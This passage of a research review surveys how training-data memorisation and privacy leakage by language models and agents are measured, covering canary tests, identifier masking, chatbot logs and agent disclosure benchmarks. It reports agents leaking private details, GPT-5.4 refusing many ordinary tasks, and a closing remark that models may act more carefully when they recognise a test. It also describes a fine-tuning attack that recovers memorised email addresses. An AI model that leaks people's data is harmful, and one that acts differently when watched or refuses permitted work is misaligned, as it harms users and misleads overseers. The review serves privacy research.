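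Repeated records are harder to protect this way because GPT-5.5 rewrote each copy separately. If it missed a name in 1% of copies, independently, a record with 64 copies would have a 47% chance of at least one miss (1 − 0.99⁶⁴). Most of the remaining leakage came from isolated failures. Among the 20 canaries with 16 copies, Qwen3.5-4B produced one canary's medicine 0.5% of the time and the others almost never.

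In this study, a privacy score for the training text did predict what models memorised. Zhao and colleagues had another model, GPT-5.6, compare original records with their rewrites and rate the privacy of each rewriting method. The ratings had a rank correlation of 0.89 with how well the medicines stayed secret in the trained model. The comparison covers only rewrites by GPT models, and GPT-5.6 compared whole records rather than a fixed list of identifiers. The result therefore supports careful review of the training text more than it supports recall as a measure.

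### How the training data affect the score

Masking only part of the training data can make memorisation worse. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned gpt-oss-20b to sort bank customers' questions by topic. In the planted records (canaries), the correct answer also included the customer's name and a four-digit reference code. Some versions also showed the code in the question, and others had [redacted] in its place.

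When the training questions showed the code, the model learned to copy it. The researchers then hid the code to test whether the model remembered it, and median exposure was still below 1.2 bits after 64 appearances. When the researchers redacted the code from the training questions, the model could predict it only by associating it with the customer's other details, and median exposure reached the maximum of 13.29 bits within 16 appearances. (The maximum is higher here because there are 10,000 possible codes.)

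A support desk could easily make this mistake by masking Keller's message but leaving "We'll call you on 555-0142" in the reply that the model learns to write. The model then can't copy the number from the message, so training encourages it to memorise the number instead.

A canary's score also depends on the other canaries in the run. Median exposure for canaries with four copies was 3.36 bits when every canary had four copies, but it reached the maximum when the run included canaries with more copies. Zhao and colleagues mixed canaries with 1 to 64 copies in one run, and canaries made up 32% of their training records. Their scores for rarely repeated medicines may therefore be higher than they would be for similar details in ordinary data.

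Exposure also depends on when canaries appear in training. When each canary appeared eight times and the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the model) was constant, median exposure was 3.68 bits for canaries seen early in training and 13.29 bits for those seen late. When the learning rate fell during training, early canaries scored higher than late ones. A low score from one such test is therefore weak evidence that other records are safe.

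### Email addresses a model can guess

Tests on real identifiers have to rule out guessing. If Keller's email address is her first name, a dot and her surname at a common provider, a model could produce it without having seen it in training.

Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, examined this problem in 32 languages. They gave models the text that preceded an email address or phone number in the training data and checked whether the models continued with the right one. The largest model reproduced 527 email addresses, or 1.08%. On average, about 90% of a recovered address already appeared in the prompt, compared with 50% of an address the model failed to recover. In cases where the prompt and the identifier overlapped by less than half, recovery fell almost to zero. Many of the recovered phone numbers came after a nearly identical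 number, such as a fax line.

They conclude that earlier studies substantially overestimated the risk, but their models are fairly small, with at most 13 billion parameters. Zhang and Mireshghallah's results for DeepSeek-V3.1 on hard-to-guess Enron addresses suggest that large models memorise some identifiers.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sleeping Secrets*, studied whether fine-tuning can bring back addresses that a model seems to have forgotten. They trained models on 3,000 pairs of names and Enron addresses, 100 of which were the targets, and then on unrelated Wikipedia text, which made the models worse at recalling the targets. The attacker then prompts the model for people's addresses and fine-tunes it on the 50 answers to which the model assigns the highest probability, whether right or wrong, so the attacker needs no real addresses.

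This attack raised recovery by 6 to 21 targets out of 100 across six models. The largest gain was for GPT-2 Medium, from 42 to 63. But Li and colleagues had derived the names from the addresses, so an address beginning "alice.smith" gave the name Alice Smith. A model could get many targets right by learning this pattern.

They used two controls to separate memory from guessing. One was a model trained the same way but without the 100 targets. The other was an opaque dataset of invented names paired with random 12-character addresses, so the name gave no clue to the address.

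| Targets recovered, out of 100 | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Enron addresses, model had seen the targets | 42 | 63 |
| Enron addresses, model had not seen the targets | 13 | 13 |
| Random addresses, model had seen the targets | 1 | 1 to 2 |
| Random addresses, model had not seen the targets | 0 | 0 |

Guessing alone produced 13 correct Enron addresses, so the 42 recovered before the attack overstate what the model remembered. The attack's gain of 21 depended on earlier exposure, since the same fine-tuning did not help the model that had never seen the targets. But the attack recovered almost none of the random addresses, which suggests that it needs both some memory of the target and a pattern in the address.

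The comparison isn't perfectly fair, because recall of the random addresses had already fallen to 1% and there may have been little left to recover. Another experiment by Li and colleagues avoids this problem. When they left out addresses at enron.com to remove the most obvious pattern, an earlier version of the attack raised recovery only from 46.0% to 46.7%. Fine-tuning on 50 real pairs raised it to 80.7%, so an attacker who already has some genuine addresses may be much more dangerous.

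Models can also memorise identifiers that nobody could guess. Before the unrelated training, the model recalled 95% of the random addresses. Keller's phone number is more like a random address than a name-based one. An assistant might repeat the number right after training on her tickets, but once it had stopped doing so, this attack would probably not recover the number.

### Replacing identifiers before training

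Kapelinski and Kreutz tested a kind of identifier that the masking software does cover. They planted ten copies each of 20 network identifiers, such as IP addresses and host names, among 3,000 vulnerability-scan records, and fine-tuned four small models. They ranked each identifier against 100 similar ones, so the maximum exposure is log₂(101), or 6.66 bits.

In half the runs, before training, software replaced every listed identifier with a code computed from a secret key. The other runs kept the original identifiers. The table shows the effect of replacement separately from the effect of changes in the training method.

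| Mean exposure of the original identifiers, in bits | Originals, ordinary training | Codes, ordinary training | Originals, larger batches | Originals, larger batches and differential privacy (ε = 8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 3.39 | 1.31 | 1.38 | 1.54 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 4.36 | 2.60 | 2.83 | 2.60 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4.87 | 2.16 | 3.20 | 2.68 |
| VaultGemma 1B | 3.60 | 1.40 | 1.24 | 1.26 |

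The two ordinary-training columns average the canaries slightly differently from the other two, which shifts the results by about 0.1 bits.

Replacement alone cut exposure by 40% to 61%. Kapelinski and Kreutz put chance-level exposure at about 1 bit, the score for a middle rank, but the average over all 101 possible ranks is 1.40 bits. Against that 1.40-bit baseline, replacement brought Gemma and VaultGemma down to chance and removed about 60% of the exposure above chance for Qwen3 and 78% for Llama. The remaining excess may not be memorisation, because some planted identifiers may look more plausible than their alternatives. Scoring the models before training, as Zhao and colleagues did, would help show whether they do.

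The models did not memorise the codes in place of the identifiers. Exposure of the codes stayed between 0.88 and 1.63 bits, and nobody could turn a code back into an identifier without the key. Together with the results on coined medicines, this suggests that recall on training data can help predict memorisation, but only for the types of detail the tool covers.

Changing the training method also reduced exposure, even with the original identifiers in place. Ordinary training updated the model after every 4 records, about 2,400 times in all. Other runs updated it after every 32 records, about 300 times in all, and stored its weights less precisely. Exposure was 36% to 66% lower in these runs. Adding differential privacy produced no significant further reduction, although it provides a formal guarantee that the other methods lack. Comparing only ordinary training with differentially private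 training would therefore make differential privacy appear responsible for the whole reduction.

Kapelinski and Kreutz attribute most of the fall to fewer updates. When they stopped ordinary training after about 300 updates, exposure fell by a similar amount on average. But with 4 records per update, each canary would have appeared only about 4 times in the shortened run instead of 30, which could reduce memorisation by itself. The comparison with and without differential privacy is sounder, because both kinds of run had about 300 updates and each canary appeared about 30 times in both.

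The same problem affects the differential privacy result in Zhao and colleagues' study. Direct training used batches of 4 records, and differentially private training used batches of about 512. Over two passes through 7,340 records, direct training made roughly 3,670 updates, compared with about 29 for differentially private training. The low exposure of 1.74 and 1.56 bits, and the large loss of usefulness, may have occurred partly because the models had barely trained on the records. Privacy-aware rewriting used the same batch size as direct training, so the fall in exposure to 2.21 and 1.71 bits is better evidence that changing the text prevented memorisation.

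## Assistants and agents that see real identifiers

If Marta Keller types her phone number into a support chat, the assistant can reveal the number without having trained on it. An assistant with access to her email and calendar can read many details she never meant to give it.

### What people tell chatbots

*Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024) examined what people had typed to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in WildChat. The researchers sampled 5,000 English conversations, at most one per IP address, had GPT-4 label each user's task, and ran Microsoft's Azure PII detector on the text. The detector found PII in over 70% of queries, even though WildChat's makers had already run Presidio on the collection. PII also appeared where few people would expect it, in 48% of translation requests and 16% of code-editing requests, presumably because users paste in whole letters and files.

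The 70% figure probably overstates how many real people were exposed. It includes the names of organisations and of characters in stories, and many WildChat users asked for stories. But the detector also missed sensitive content that contained no PII. For example, one user asked how much cannabis to put in milk for microdosing. Almost 15% of queries mentioned a sensitive topic, such as drug use or sexual preferences.

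WildChat offered free access to people who agreed to share their chats, so it may have attracted users with something to hide from OpenAI. More recent studies avoid this problem by asking ChatGPT users to donate their existing histories. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) collected 138,000 conversations from 300 people, running up to January 2026. They averaged 6.0 exchanges, compared with 2.6 among WildChat's most active users, leaving more room for personal details to accumulate. By mid-2025, most of the donors were revealing personal data.

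In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) found personal information in 34.5% of 1.24 million messages donated by users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. Of the messages with personal information, 25% were mainly about work or education, 19% about habits and 12% about mood or personality. Only 2% were classed as personal identifiers and another 2% as account credentials. Each message received a single category, so a message about work may also contain a name. Even so, masking tools don't seem to look for most of the types of detail these users revealed.

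ChatGPT also stores some of these details for later conversations. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) studied 7,051 entries that an older version of its memory feature had saved for the same pool of donors. In over 95% of cases, the user's message contained no request to remember anything. About 41% of the entries held health information, a broad category that includes an age or occupation mentioned in a health question. If Keller mentions an illness once, the assistant may therefore still have that fact months later, when she asks for help with something unrelated.

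### Tasks that need the real details

Suppose Keller asks an assistant to book a courier to collect her broken card reader. The courier needs her address. Her inbox also contains a letter from her doctor with a diagnosis, which the courier should not receive. The booking fails if software masks everything the assistant reads, but without any masking the assistant has to decide what to pass on.

Software can show the assistant [ADDRESS] and restore the real address when the booking goes out, but then the assistant can't check which couriers serve the area. The assistant also controls what information each recipient gets, so if it writes "please allow extra time, as the customer has [DIAGNOSIS]", the same software will fill in the diagnosis.

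Users often accept that a task needs real details. The students in *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026) tended to share sensitive information when they thought it mattered for the chatbot's response.

Such tasks should be judged by contextual integrity, meaning whether each detail reaches only the people who should have it. A disclosure test gives a model some details it must pass on and others it must withhold, then counts how often the model makes each kind of error.

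### Knowing the norm and following it

The approach goes back to two benchmarks from 2024. *MPCI-Bench* (2026) describes ConfAIde, by Mireshghallah, Kim and colleagues, as a test of whether models can judge if a flow of information is appropriate in invented scenarios. PrivacyLens added a test of behaviour. It turns a privacy norm into a short story, then into a record of an agent's work so far. The model answers questions about whether sharing the information would be acceptable, and separately produces the agent's next action, such as an email.

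A model can give the right answer about a norm and then break it. Goel and Gurevych (2026), in *Capable but Careless*, found indirect evidence of this when they told three agents to name the recipient and the relevant norms before writing a message. The share of attempted tasks with a leak fell from 51.7% to 16.2%. The instruction didn't specify what to withhold in each case, so the agents evidently knew more about the norms than they had been applying.

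Recent models still do poorly on PrivacyLens. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) reports a lowest leak rate of 38.3% on it, for both GPT-5.4-mini and a model trained in the study to protect privacy.

Such rates depend heavily on the scoring. *PrivacyFlow* (2026), which presents a system for protecting privacy in agents, reports 91 apparent failures on a one-step version of PrivacyLens, but on closer inspection only 47 were real failures by the agent. If the same proportion of the 38.3% were false alarms, the true rate would be about 20%, though the two studies scored their results differently.

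### Agents with access to several apps

Goel and Gurevych built AgentCIBench to test agents in a workspace with six apps: messages, a calendar, maps, a to-do list, a code editor and a shop. Each of its 117 scenarios lists items that the agent's output must include and items that it must leave out. The agent completes the task if its output includes every required item, and it leaks if the output includes any forbidden item. In the main test, the agent reads the contents of the apps as text and produces a single message, calendar event or note.

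| Model | Task success | Leakage | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81.2% | 13.7% | 1.7% |
| Qwen 3.6 Max | 82.1% | 97.4% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 44.4% | 18.8% | 41.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.6% | 98.3% | 0% |
| Average of all 15 | 68.8% | 67.9% | – |

Claude Opus 4.7 and Qwen 3.6 Max are a real example of the difference between the support desk's two assistants, which were equally accurate but treated phone numbers differently. Their success rates are within a point of each other, but their leakage rates are 84 points apart. GPT-5.4 leaked relatively little, partly because it refused many tasks. It leaked in 32.4% of the tasks it attempted.

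*AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 936 longer tasks, in which agents use tools to read and write in 11 applications, including Gmail, Slack, WhatsApp and PayPal. In one task, a recruiting coordinator asks the agent to email an engineering manager an update on job candidates. The source files record that one candidate disclosed a misdemeanour from 2017, which the manager is not authorised to see. An agent running on GPT-6 Astra included the misdemeanour in the email.

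The table shows six of the twelve agents. An agent here is a model together with the software that connects it to its tools.

| Model | Software | Task success | Leakage, first run | Leakage in any of five runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Code | 97.1% | 32.5% | 46.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | OpenClaw | 96.7% | 43.6% | 58.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenClaw | 95.4% | 36.9% | 48.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI Agents SDK | 96.9% | 45.0% | 54.1% |
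| Kimi K3 | OpenClaw | 98.2% | 88.4% | 97.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google ADK | 99.0% | 94.4% | 98.2% |

Each of the twelve agents completed between 93.8% and 99.3% of tasks, so task success is almost useless for judging how much they leak. Leakage also depends on the software surrounding the model. Claude Opus 5 leaked in 11 percentage points more tasks with OpenClaw than with Claude Code, so results from testing a model in one product may not apply to another.

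Leaks tend to recur in the same tasks. If Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code had an independent 32.5% chance of leaking in every run of every task, about 86% of tasks would have leaked at least once in five runs (1 − 0.675⁵), but only 46% did.

Masking tools rarely cover the types of detail that agents leaked most. On average, the agents leaked 17.1% of credit card details and 29.4% of social security numbers, but 76.5% of booking details and 84.7% of personal preferences. Detectors are good at finding numbers with a fixed format, which agents already leak less often. A filter that caught every card and social security number would not stop most of the other leaks.

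Part of this difference may come from the answer key. Guo and colleagues had a person check 157 of the details that agents were supposed to protect, and the checker agreed with 94.3% of the labels. In one disagreement, the checker thought an agent could reasonably share certain preferences with hotel staff.

The leakage rates in both benchmarks are probably much higher than for ordinary requests. Guo and colleagues reworded requests in ways that encourage oversharing, for example by asking for a complete briefing or exact quotations. They then kept only the tasks on which another agent, running on GPT-5.6 Sol, had leaked something. Goel and Gurevych used a search that favoured scenarios in which trial agents completed the task and leaked. They advise readers to use the rates to compare agents, not to estimate the risk in deployment.

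Even the rankings may depend on the test. In AgentCIScope, Claude models leaked far less than Kimi K3. *Do Phone-Use Agents Respect Your Privacy?* (2026) tested agents in ten mock phone apps, including imitations of a pharmacy and a doctor-booking service. Claude had the highest task success but came fourth on average privacy, and Kimi came first on privacy. The two studies define privacy differently and may have used different versions of these models, so their results don't directly contradict each other. But a company choosing an agent for phones shouldn't rely on a ranking from office tasks.

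### Assistants that search documents or remember

Some assistants look up a user's documents before answering. *PrivacyBench* (2025) tested such assistants in conversations designed to draw out secrets, and they revealed a secret in 15.8% of conversations on average. GPT-5-Nano did best, at 6.32%. The search software retrieved documents containing secrets 62.8% of the time, which left the model as the only safeguard.

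The benchmark CIMemories measures how often an assistant's responses reveal stored facts about a user that should stay private, and how many of the relevant facts they include. When *PrivacyAlign* applied this test, GPT-5.5 had the lowest violation rate, at 2.6%. But GPT-5.5 had also labelled which facts should stay private in each situation, making about 2.16 million separate judgements. *PrivacyAlign* notes that this probably favoured GPT-5.5, since a model is likely to agree with its own labels.

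A test can also miss leaks by checking only the final answer. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025) reports leaks in the final answers and the reasoning of agents that completed most of their tasks, but its main score counts only the final answers, leaving out tool logs and memory. If Keller's assistant put her diagnosis in a search query while looking for a courier, such a score would miss it.

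### A "privacy preservation rate" based on refusals

TrustGen, a broad test of trustworthiness, reports a "privacy preservation rate" for 19 models, which is the share of malicious questions that a model refuses to answer. Because of its name, the rate could be mistaken for something like the privacy score *P* in PII-Bench, which measures how much of the PII in a text a tool has removed.

*On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025), which presents the benchmark, describes how language models generated these questions from laws and reported privacy violations, then added an excuse to each one. In one example, someone claiming to be a thriller writer asks how to gather private information from students without their knowledge. GPT-4o judged whether each model refused.

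Claude 3 Haiku had the highest rate, at 94.82%, compared with 75.32% for GPT-4o and 57.78% for Llama 3.1 70B. The benchmark counts only refusal as a sign that a model understands privacy, so a made-up answer is marked as a failure even if it reveals nothing about anyone.

This is a reasonable way to test whether a model will help someone violate other people's privacy. It doesn't test whether the model protects personal data it has been given, because the questions don't contain any. Some questions have little to do with personal data, such as one about evading Algeria's restrictions on selling goods that infringe intellectual property.

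A model can therefore do well on one of the three kinds of score and badly on another. A model that refused every request would have a perfect TrustGen rate and would never disclose Keller's diagnosis, but it could not book her courier. Another model could refuse every malicious question and still include the diagnosis in an ordinary booking, and *P* would be the same for both models.

### Do masking scores predict disclosure?

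No published study seems to compare masking scores with disclosure rates for the same models, or disclosure test results with logged incidents. The available evidence on predictive validity is indirect.

In the closest experiment, Goel and Gurevych had a separate model, Qwen-3.6-35B, remove private details from each of an agent's messages before it was sent. Across Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-v4-Pro, leakage fell from 37.7% to 10.2%, but task success also fell, from 63.3% to 22.5%. The filter had no information about what the task required, so it also removed details that the recipient needed. Instructions about what to share worked better, reducing leakage to between 12.5% and 15.4% while raising task success by 16 to 23 points.

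This experiment shows that redaction can reduce disclosure, but it used only one filter and didn't report that filter's recall on a masking benchmark, so it can't show whether filters with higher recall leak less. They might not, because an item such as Keller's address has to stay in one message and be removed from another. A masking benchmark that expects the same treatment in both messages would mark a filter wrong on one of them even if it handled both correctly.

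Goel and Gurevych also ran a more realistic test, in which two agents operated the apps themselves on 50 scenarios. Many runs reached the 20-step limit before the agent had produced anything. Among the runs that did produce something, Claude Opus 4.7 leaked in 6 of 14 (43%) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 8 of 10 (80%). In the simpler text version, they leaked in 14.0% and 54.5% of attempted tasks, respectively. The text version ranked the two agents in the same order but gave lower rates. The rates from the app test are very uncertain because so few runs produced anything. For example, 6 out of 14 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 21% to 67%.

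In one of these runs, the user asked Claude Opus 4.7 to send a colleague a status update with the remaining items on a to-do list. The agent sent all 12 items, including reminders about a plumber, a vet and a dry-cleaner. *Privacy in Action* (2025) also compared prepared scenarios with live ones and identified irrelevant information as a major cause of leaks in the live runs. A real inbox probably contains much more irrelevant information than a test workspace.

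AgentCIBench and AgentCIScope also rely on invented people and relationships. In a test, the answer key specifies that a hiring manager must not see a candidate's record, but in a real company the manager may already know about it, or the candidate may have asked the recruiter to explain it. The agent would need to know this history to decide correctly, and so would anyone counting violations in real logs.

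Models may also behave differently if they recognise that they are being tested. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, warns that test results could then fail to predict behaviour in deployment. The study concerns alignment tests, but disclosure tests could have the same problem, since a workspace with a few tidy files and one obvious secret looks artificial. A model that noticed this would presumably be more careful than usual, so the measured leakage rate would be too low. Deliberately choosing difficult tasks raises the rate, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.
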